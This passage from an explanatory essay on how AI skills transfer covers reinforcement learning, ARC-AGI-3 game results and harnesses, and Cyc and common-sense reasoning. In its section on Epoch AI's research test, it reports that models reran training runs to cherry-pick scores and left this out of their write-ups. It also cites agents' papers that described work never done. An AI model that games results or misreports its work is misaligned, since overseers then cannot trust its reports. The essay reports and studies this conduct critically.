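Here *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) are the two models' probabilities for a word *w*, and the sum covers every possible word. If the models agree completely, *D* is 0. If one gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the other gives each 0.5, *D* is about 0.19. On instruction-following, the divergence from the original model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning on short solutions.

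In one example of what such a change can do, the researchers asked for a resignation email, with the request repeated word for word at the start. The reinforcement-learning model repeated the request and wrote the email. The fine-tuned model began by discussing what the user wanted, continued for more than 3,000 words and word fragments without making progress, and never wrote the email, though it may have been able to.

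The evidence that smaller changes preserve abilities is less convincing, because the size of the shift in a network's internal activity doesn't explain how much ability it loses. On non-reasoning tasks, the shift was 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after fine-tuning on long solutions, yet the first model improved and the second got much worse. The copy that imitated short solutions shifted by 113.7 but lost less ability than the one that imitated long solutions.

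The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was also 50 times as high for fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning. The two methods normally need different rates, but fine-tuning at a lower rate might have done less damage. Cheng and colleagues used the same two rates, so their experiment doesn't test this possibility.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a test of whether the feedback matters. Reinforcement learning on artificial reasoning problems improved performance on other tasks when the rewards depended on correct answers, but not when they were unrelated to correctness. Fine-tuning on correct proofs taught the model the original task but didn't improve its performance on other tasks either. Practice with reinforcement learning is therefore not enough without feedback on which attempts succeeded.

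### Which strategies survive

Cheng and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, in which a model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. In their simplified mathematical model, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that the training problems favour most and removes the rest. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem becomes

(original probability of strategies that are both favoured and suitable) / (original probability of all favoured strategies)

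For example, a model might choose strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before training. If training favours A and B, C disappears and the chance of choosing B rises to 0.375 (0.3 / 0.8). The model gets better at problems that require B and worse at problems that require C. Fine-tuning is riskier because it keeps only strategies that appeared in the worked solutions. If those solutions always used A, B would disappear too.

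Real models change in roughly this way, though they don't discard strategies so neatly. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, but the original model might have used them occasionally if it had made more attempts.

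On this account, transfer depends on the methods that two kinds of problem share, much as Thorndike and Woodworth proposed for people. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) tested the idea within mathematics by training five models either on problems from the same topic as the test or on problems from another topic that required the same approach. Practising the same approach worked better in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points in one experiment and 14.3 in the other, even though problems from the same topic looked more like the test problems. Training may therefore help a model more with unfamiliar topics where a familiar method works than with familiar topics that need a new method.

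### Mathematics at the frontier

Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat these experiments on the strongest models. The companies train these models on mathematics, programming, conversation and much else, so if a model is good at both proofs and emails, we can't tell whether one skill helped with the other. Somebody would have to train a second copy without the mathematics to find out.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, in September 2026. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the best models.

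That same month, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find it. Their computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. The agents' contribution to the approach is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

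### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI has also tested whether such models can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to train language models. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it. Each had no internet access and 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and analyse the results.

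On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance, according to Owen and Bye.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and picking out good ones. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

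Besides lacking original ideas, models had difficulty making a known idea work, much as a person can know about freezers without using that knowledge in a power cut. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about the human method in training. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of it, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but dropped it after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original paper's result.

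The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a human method already known to have succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail. To compare the models with researchers, Epoch AI would need to give several people the same task, time and computing power. The misleading write-ups are a problem however well people would have done, because somebody has to check all the work before using any of it.

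### A "growing chasm"?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They report that agents have improved rapidly at the verifiable tasks in most tests of AI research, but that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that agents wrote in an open-ended test.

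Training could plausibly explain such a gap. Models get the most practice on tasks that are easiest to check, because a program can score a proof or a piece of code far more reliably than it can judge whether a research question was worth asking. If little of that practice transfers to other tasks, as the experiments on smaller models suggest, a model could become excellent at mathematics but remain a poor researcher.

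Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found a similar weakness in other sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Nine leading agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met every condition. Of these papers, 114 also failed a check for honesty and accuracy, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave figures that contradicted its records.

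Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the models could "not yet" automate the work.

The best argument against a deep divide between checkable and open-ended tasks starts with mathematics. A proof is easy to check, but finding one is partly an open-ended task, because checking doesn't show which approach to try and most approaches to a famous problem lead nowhere. Epoch AI's research test seems more checkable because it had a numerical score, but each measurement took a lot of computing and luck could affect it. An agent that keeps resubmitting a useless training method may therefore eventually get a good score, whereas a proof checker rejects a bad proof every time. Having exact feedback that takes little computing may matter more than which category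 a task belongs to.

OpenAI's figures don't fit the two categories well either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described its agents' performance as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Programmers can usually test whether such software works, so the agents had trouble with verifiable work too.

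Performance on open-ended work is also improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The gap with mathematics still widened over roughly the same period, because the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose by more than 90 percentage points. But mathematics scores can't go above 100%, so the gap on these two tests will start to close if freelance scores keep improving. A single round of rejected papers can't show whether the broader gap is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly.

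Agents may also speed up research without being able to do a whole project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and found no bottleneck that would stop it continuing. People at Anthropic can supply ideas and judgement where the agents lack them, whereas the agents in Epoch AI's test worked alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, so a disappointing test result may soon be out of date.

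In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that models struggled to learn from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* later found that three newer models improved substantially over ten games. These models learned from their mistakes without anybody retraining them on the game, which KataGo's fixed network could not do during a match.

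## Unfamiliar games without instructions

AlphaZero, KataGo and the models trained on mathematics all had a lot of practice at the kind of task researchers then tested. Someone who opens an unfamiliar phone game with no instructions has no such practice. They press a few things, see what changes, and gradually work out how to win. This takes improvisation but very little everyday knowledge, so such games can test improvisation more or less on its own.

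### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed judging a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills rather than by how much skill it already has. He later founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop to run tests based on this idea. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

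The definition discounts skill that comes from huge amounts of training data, because a developer can use enough data to produce that kind of skill at almost any single task. If a person reached AlphaZero's strength at chess after ten thousand games instead of 44 million, the two would be evenly matched, although the person had learned far more from each game and would probably learn a new game faster too. Chen and colleagues take the opposite view, with their example of the slow-learning chess master.

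The foundation's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the best scores of OpenAI's general models rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Then o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. By the end of that year, the best system ARC Prize had verified scored 54%, and in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4%.

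The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this rise. A developer can use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of plain numbers without naming the test. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", the colours that ARC-AGI puzzles use for those numbers, so its training data had evidently included many of these puzzles.

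### A game that nobody explains

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small, handmade video games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, and made them harder than the public games and unlike them, so that practice on the public ones would be of limited use.

The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't matter. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. An AI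 model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

In the game code-named cd82, the player sees a container and, in the top left corner of the screen, a pattern. One key turns the container. Another dips it in paint, and part of the picture changes colour. The player now knows what two of the keys do, but not what they are for. The player still has to notice that the side that gets painted depends on which way the container faces, and guess that the pattern in the corner is the picture to produce. After that, the player only has to turn the container to the right angle, dip it, and compare the result with the pattern.

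ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 completed all six levels. Of the other three, two never got past the second level, so the hard part seems to be working out what kind of game it is.

### What the score means

To set a human standard, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at each game, with no instructions and a limit of about 20 minutes. They earned a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they completed. Usually ten or a few more people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two people completed.

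This is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, although a typical person can't solve them all. In the records for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, compared with two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest.

The score for an AI depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it finishes. In a trial competition in 2025, the winning program had mainly learned which actions would change the screen, and kept trying them in the hope of hitting on a solution. Counting actions penalises this sort of search. For each level that the AI completes,

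level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took, and *h* is the median number among the people who completed the level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. If the median person needs 20 actions and the AI needs 40, the AI scores (20/40)² = 25%. An AI that beats the median earns a small bonus, which can make up for a level in the same game where it took more actions than the median.

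Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose the AI matched the median person on the first level, scored 25% on the second, as in the example, and got stuck on the third. Its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25%) / 15 = 10%. The final result is the average over all games.

These rules make low scores look worse than they are. An AI that completed every level of every game, but took twice as many actions as the median person, would score 25%. The usual comparison with a human score of 100% is also a little misleading, because 100% represents someone who completes every level at the median pace. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

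### How models misread the games

In the spring of 2026, even the leading models scored far below that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of the two models' play. The foundation used AI tools to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

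Models most often failed because they saw what an action did but never worked out a rule for winning from it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never connected either fact with the pattern in the corner, and scored zero. In another game, it discovered that it could rotate a shape and then put it in place. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the aim, and mistook changes in the top row of the screen for progress.

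Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 approached cd82 as if it were about falling sand or filling areas with colour, and treated a game about key combinations as *Breakout*, in which the player knocks out bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle. It then wasted actions testing whether the new game worked like the old one. People also draw analogies with games they know, often usefully, but the model inferred how to play the whole game from a slight visual resemblance. This is close to the fuzzy matching that Ullman suspects in language models generally.

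Sometimes a model won a level without understanding why. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character. That level was forgiving enough for the mistake not to matter, but the second required matching shapes and pushing things. Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. Its early success had made the wrong theory look right, and a score that counted only completed levels would still have given it credit for the first.

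When they failed, Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it, while GPT-5.5 tended to consider many and commit to none. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but then considered *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi. The test software may have contributed to this indecision. OpenAI later found that the software discarded its models' private reasoning after every action, and a model that can't recall why it settled on an idea is likely to keep reconsidering it.

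### From under 1% to nearly 100%

Scores stayed very low until the summer. The best verified result at the end of June was 1.5% (Karten, *Continual Harness*, 2026). In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and then Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The next big jump came in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

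| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

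In the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly expected that AI models would still need many more actions than people even once they could complete the games. Unlike GPT-6 Astra, DQN had needed hours of aimless play to learn a single Atari game.

The comparison with people slightly favors Astra. People had limited time and earned their bonus for finishing a game, so it often made more sense for them to press a key and see what happened than to think for another minute. A model can think for as long as its developer will pay for, and none of that thinking counts as an action. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus the bonus.

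Astra's notes to itself during play were unusually compact. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, whether it is carrying anything and which way it faces. Others list a sequence of moves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Opus 5 had already done something similar in July, when it worked out equations for reflections in a game. Both models wrote down rules and planned with them, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do with the container and the paint.

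### What a model remembers between moves

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from the same model on the same games. The 62.7% run used higher reasoning effort, but at that level Astra still scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference.

A model of this kind reasons privately before it replies. The standard harness passes the model's visible reply, including any notes, on to the next turn but discards the private reasoning. In the version OpenAI examined in July, it also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and has the model's own software condense a long record instead of truncating it. When OpenAI made these two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote only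 a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

Preserved reasoning may not be the whole explanation. The foundation also ran Astra with reasoning switched off, which should leave little to preserve, and changing the harness still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. How the software handles a long history probably matters a great deal too.

The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which is a good reason to prefer the higher score as a measure of improvisation. Many of them would have done badly at cd82 if they had forgotten everything except their written notes after each key press. The extra memory is also not specific to these games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a statement in which Chollet accepted general settings that are available to every customer, but ruled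 out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

The foundation has kept the standard harness alongside the other one because the standard harness is the same for all companies' models and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. Deciding what to write down for a reader who remembers nothing is a skill, and Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be better at it than GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard score may also be a better guide to how a model will perform when a customer puts it into software that doesn't suit it.

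The low scores in the spring therefore understated what the models could do. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games in a harness from the chip company NVIDIA, which gives a model a memory and other tools. Those games are easier than the private ones, but not by enough to explain the whole difference from 0.43%. The models also improved. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier games with its reasoning preserved, whereas two months later Astra got nearly everything right on the harder ones.

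### Whose idea was it?

NVIDIA's harness and several others from outside the foundation do more than preserve a model's memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, which has the model write the rules of the game as a computer program. Whenever the game behaves differently from the program's predictions, the model has to correct the program. The model can then test plans in the program, without using any actions, before carrying them out in the real game.

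With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the standard harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%. Any game with a score below 80% got a second run with a stronger model or setting, and only the better result counted. This procedure was a little generous, but it can't account for a difference of 80 points.

It is unclear whether the model or the people who designed the harness deserve the credit. One reason to credit the model is that Schema leaves its weights unchanged, and the model has to discover for itself what the objects are, how they move and what counts as winning. On this view, the designers are like a physics teacher who tells students to write down a hypothesis and test it, but leaves the physics to them. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave a similar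 system the same instructions for every game, with no hints about any of them, and blocked the routes he had found by which the agent might have picked up hidden information.

But a model that has to be told how to investigate is improvising less than one that thinks of a method unaided. The advice also contains some knowledge about the test, because the designers knew the model would enter a small world where the same action always has the same effect. Writing an exact program is an excellent idea in that kind of world, but a much worse one in a less predictable setting, such as a party.

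Before the launch, an experiment showed how closely a harness can fit the games its designers had in mind. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games, and the foundation then tested it on others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score was 0% with or without it. The model evidently could play the first game but needed somebody else's strategy to do so, and that strategy didn't help with the second.

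By September the model was working out more of the method itself. When the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra a harness in which it could write and run code, it built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for guards on patrol, and one to check its predictions against what happened. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* had anticipated this kind of development in April. Step-by-step reasoning developed in a similar way. People first prompted models to do it, and OpenAI later trained its models to do it without being asked.

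Weaker models still depend heavily on their designers, so their scores reflect the engineers' work as well as the model's ability. The foundation's yearly competition requires entries to run without internet access on limited hardware, which rules out the leading commercial models. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part in December with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an open model that tested its guesses in short bursts of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, with no single one responsible for most of it.

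### Practice for the test?

A high score in the Provider Adapter harness doesn't depend on an outside designer's strategy, but the developer may still have trained the model on similar games. The foundation thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles. Once the 25 public games were available, any company could have produced thousands of imitations and trained its models on them, and only the companies know how much of this they did.

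The action count begins when the test begins, so it measures how much experience a system needs within a new game but not how much it had with similar games beforehand. Chollet's reason for discounting AlphaZero's skill could therefore apply to a model that looks very efficient on ARC-AGI-3. Many of the human testers must also have played video games before, though they are unlikely to have played millions.

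Results on the older puzzles are a reason for caution here, because they show that a respectable score doesn't require broad ability. One system in the 2026 competition, trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is far better than any general model could do when the puzzles came out, but a network that small is very unlikely to be generally intelligent. KinGPT's results on chess puzzles show the same thing.

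Other evidence suggests that much of the gain is general. The private games differ from the public ones by design, so a model that had practised on imitations of the public games would still have to work out new rules. Models from three companies now complete nearly all the games or get most of the way there. Some of these models also do well at games outside the test. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel and its cards explain what they do, which weakens this evidence, but it was not made for testing AI.

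According to Faisal, the foundation also thinks the recent proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. That is plausible, but the two kinds of success could also have come at the same time because companies trained for both.

The most likely answer is the intermediate one, that the best models can now improvise across a wide range of small, rule-governed worlds, whether or not they practised on similar ones. This is much broader than KataGo's ability to switch between board sizes, because nobody gives the models the current rules. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 can't show how far the ability extends beyond such worlds.

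A new kind of test would help, particularly in its first weeks, before anyone has had time to train for it. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones. In March 2026, models that were already doing well on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness caused some of this failure, so the scores were weaker evidence than they first seemed that the models' skill had not carried over. The first results on ARC-AGI-4 will be more informative if the models can retain their earlier reasoning.

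### How small the worlds are

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. It describes the games as tightly limited in scope, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals.

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who has seen a key turn the container once can rely on it from then on, and a program can predict the next screen exactly. In a kitchen or on a street, the same action may turn out differently each time. Someone who has seen one driver stop at a crossing still knows very little about whether the next one will.

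The games are closed-ended, meaning that each has a definite way to win and moves on to the next level when the player finds it. The player has to discover the goal, which is more than most tests require, but someone else has already chosen it and the player is prompted to pursue it. Hasselberger and Lott's party hosts also have to decide what to aim for. A system could complete all 135 games and still fail to drop a goal when circumstances change, for example by continuing to make omelettes during a fire.

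The designers also deliberately removed everyday knowledge. That makes the games a clean test of improvisation, but someone could play them perfectly without knowing that a freezer should stay closed in a power cut. In a game with an undo key, it would even be reasonable to try burning down the door of a locked house, because the player could reverse the damage.

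## Everyday knowledge in words, from Cyc to the car wash question

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 kept everyday knowledge out of their games. Other researchers have focused on that knowledge, often assuming that people can put most of it into sentences. If so, a programmer could give a machine common sense one sentence at a time, and a tester could check for it by asking questions.

### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat set out to write down everyday knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's description of expert systems as brittle and proposed giving programs enough general knowledge to fall back on, as people have, so that they could cope with problems their builders had not foreseen. Encyclopedias leave out much of this knowledge because their writers assume that every reader knows, for example, that an object can't be in two places at once.

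By 1995 Cyc had about a million entries. Lenat (1995), in a second article called *CYC*, gives examples. You have to be awake to eat. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. The last example is false during heart surgery, so Cyc treats its entries as true by default and assigns each one to the contexts in which it holds. When entries support different conclusions, the program compares the arguments for and against each conclusion.

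*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found knowledge to enter. The staff read ordinary text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. To tell which is meant, the reader must know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. A staff member would generalise the first fact to "animals have heads", add that two animals don't share a head, and translate both statements into formal logic.

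One of their examples asks whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc needs six rules:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. If you see an event, you know who did what.
4. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
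6. When something makes you happy, you smile.

In logic, the second rule is

(∀*x*)(∀*y*) ((person(*x*) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*)) ⇒ loves(*x*, *y*))

where ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The program starts by supposing that the parent is not smiling, and then combines statements two at a time. Rules 1 and 2 imply that people love their daughters, so this parent loves this girl. The parent saw her walk, so the parent knows about the accomplishment, is happy and smiles. That contradicts the supposition, so the program rejects it and answers yes. It can also list every step as its explanation.

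Each rule is only usually true, so an argument that depends on all six is less reliable than any one of them. If each rule held 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold about 74% of the time. An argument with twenty such rules would hold only about 36% of the time.

### Why millions of entries were not enough

Lenat's estimate of how many rules common sense requires kept rising. An interviewer in WIRED's *CYC-O* pointed out that it had gone from one million to two million and then four million. Lenat replied that the team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are" and had to add another 20 to 40 million pieces of common knowledge. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Yuxi Liu, 2025), the project eventually reached about 30 million entries after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

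Exceptions to rules were part of the trouble. Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* quotes the writer David Auerbach on the rule that cats have four legs. Some cats have lost a leg, so the rule needs a qualification, and the work of writing qualifications grew rapidly.

Reasoning with so many entries was also very slow. Cyc had a general method that could in principle draw any conclusion from them, but Lenat found that it had timed out on more than a million questions in a row, and the team switched it off. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one for chains of locations (Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States) and one for balancing chemical equations. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often wrote another specialised reasoner. Cyc was meant to cope with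 the unforeseen, but like Shanahan's multi-specialist, it still needed its engineers when it was applied to a new subject.

Cyc's record supports Brachman and Levesque's view that a larger stock of facts is not enough for common sense. This evidence is weaker because the company behind Cyc kept the system private, so outsiders couldn't measure how often it failed or tell whether it failed because it lacked facts or a good way to use them.

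### The frame problem

Logic-based programs like Cyc face a difficulty that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. Shanahan, who wrote a book about it in the 1990s, explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem*.

In its narrow form, the problem is how to tell a program what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object gives it a new colour and another that moving an object gives it a new position. Somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because its rules leave open whether moving an object also changes its colour.

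A programmer could write a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, for example that moving an object doesn't affect its colour, or that painting it doesn't affect its position. With *M* actions and *N* properties, this takes almost *M* × *N* rules, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

A far better approach would be a single rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. If you learn that somebody moved the object into a pot of paint, you should stop believing that it kept its colour. Classical logic can't express this rule, because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Researchers therefore invented logics in which conclusions can be withdrawn, and Shanahan considers the narrow problem more or less solved.

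Philosophers took up the wider problem of how a reasoner limits itself to what is relevant. Shanahan imagines a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot has to update its record of where the cup is, but not of where the teapot is. If there was a spoon in the cup, it has to update the spoon's location too. A robot that knew as much as a person couldn't check every fact each time it moved an arm. It should check only the relevant ones, and those depend on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, whereas if it is cleaning, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now exposed.

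The programmer might write rules about what is relevant in each context, but the robot then has to recognise the context. Dreyfus objected that to do this it must pick out the relevant features, which requires a still broader context, and so on without end. Fast searching doesn't help either. A search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but that doesn't explain how a system would work out that they matter to its problem.

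One reply is that people also overlook consequences, as beginners do at chess, so a machine doesn't need a perfect method. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that even an imperfect method must somehow limit which consequences the machine checks, and nobody had explained how. Language models have made this less a theoretical puzzle and more a practical question. They don't keep a list of sentences to update. They learn from examples which parts of a text are relevant to which others, though how well they learn this remains to be tested.

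### The Winograd schema challenge

In 1995 Lenat used a pair of sentences to argue that machines needed hand-written knowledge. If the police arrested the demonstrators because "they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if the reason was that "they advocated violence", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions.

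Hector Levesque, Brachman's co-author, later proposed pairs like this as a test of machine understanding. They are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair in 1972. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell the history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", followed by a question about what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. It seemed that a program would have to know that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

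The rules were meant to exclude shortcuts to the answer. The designers disallowed a sentence in which women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. They also disallowed one in which a racecar passed a school bus because it was going so "fast", since that word often appears near "racecar". The tester picked one sentence from each pair at random, so a habit such as always choosing the nearest noun would be right half the time. People usually score above 90%.

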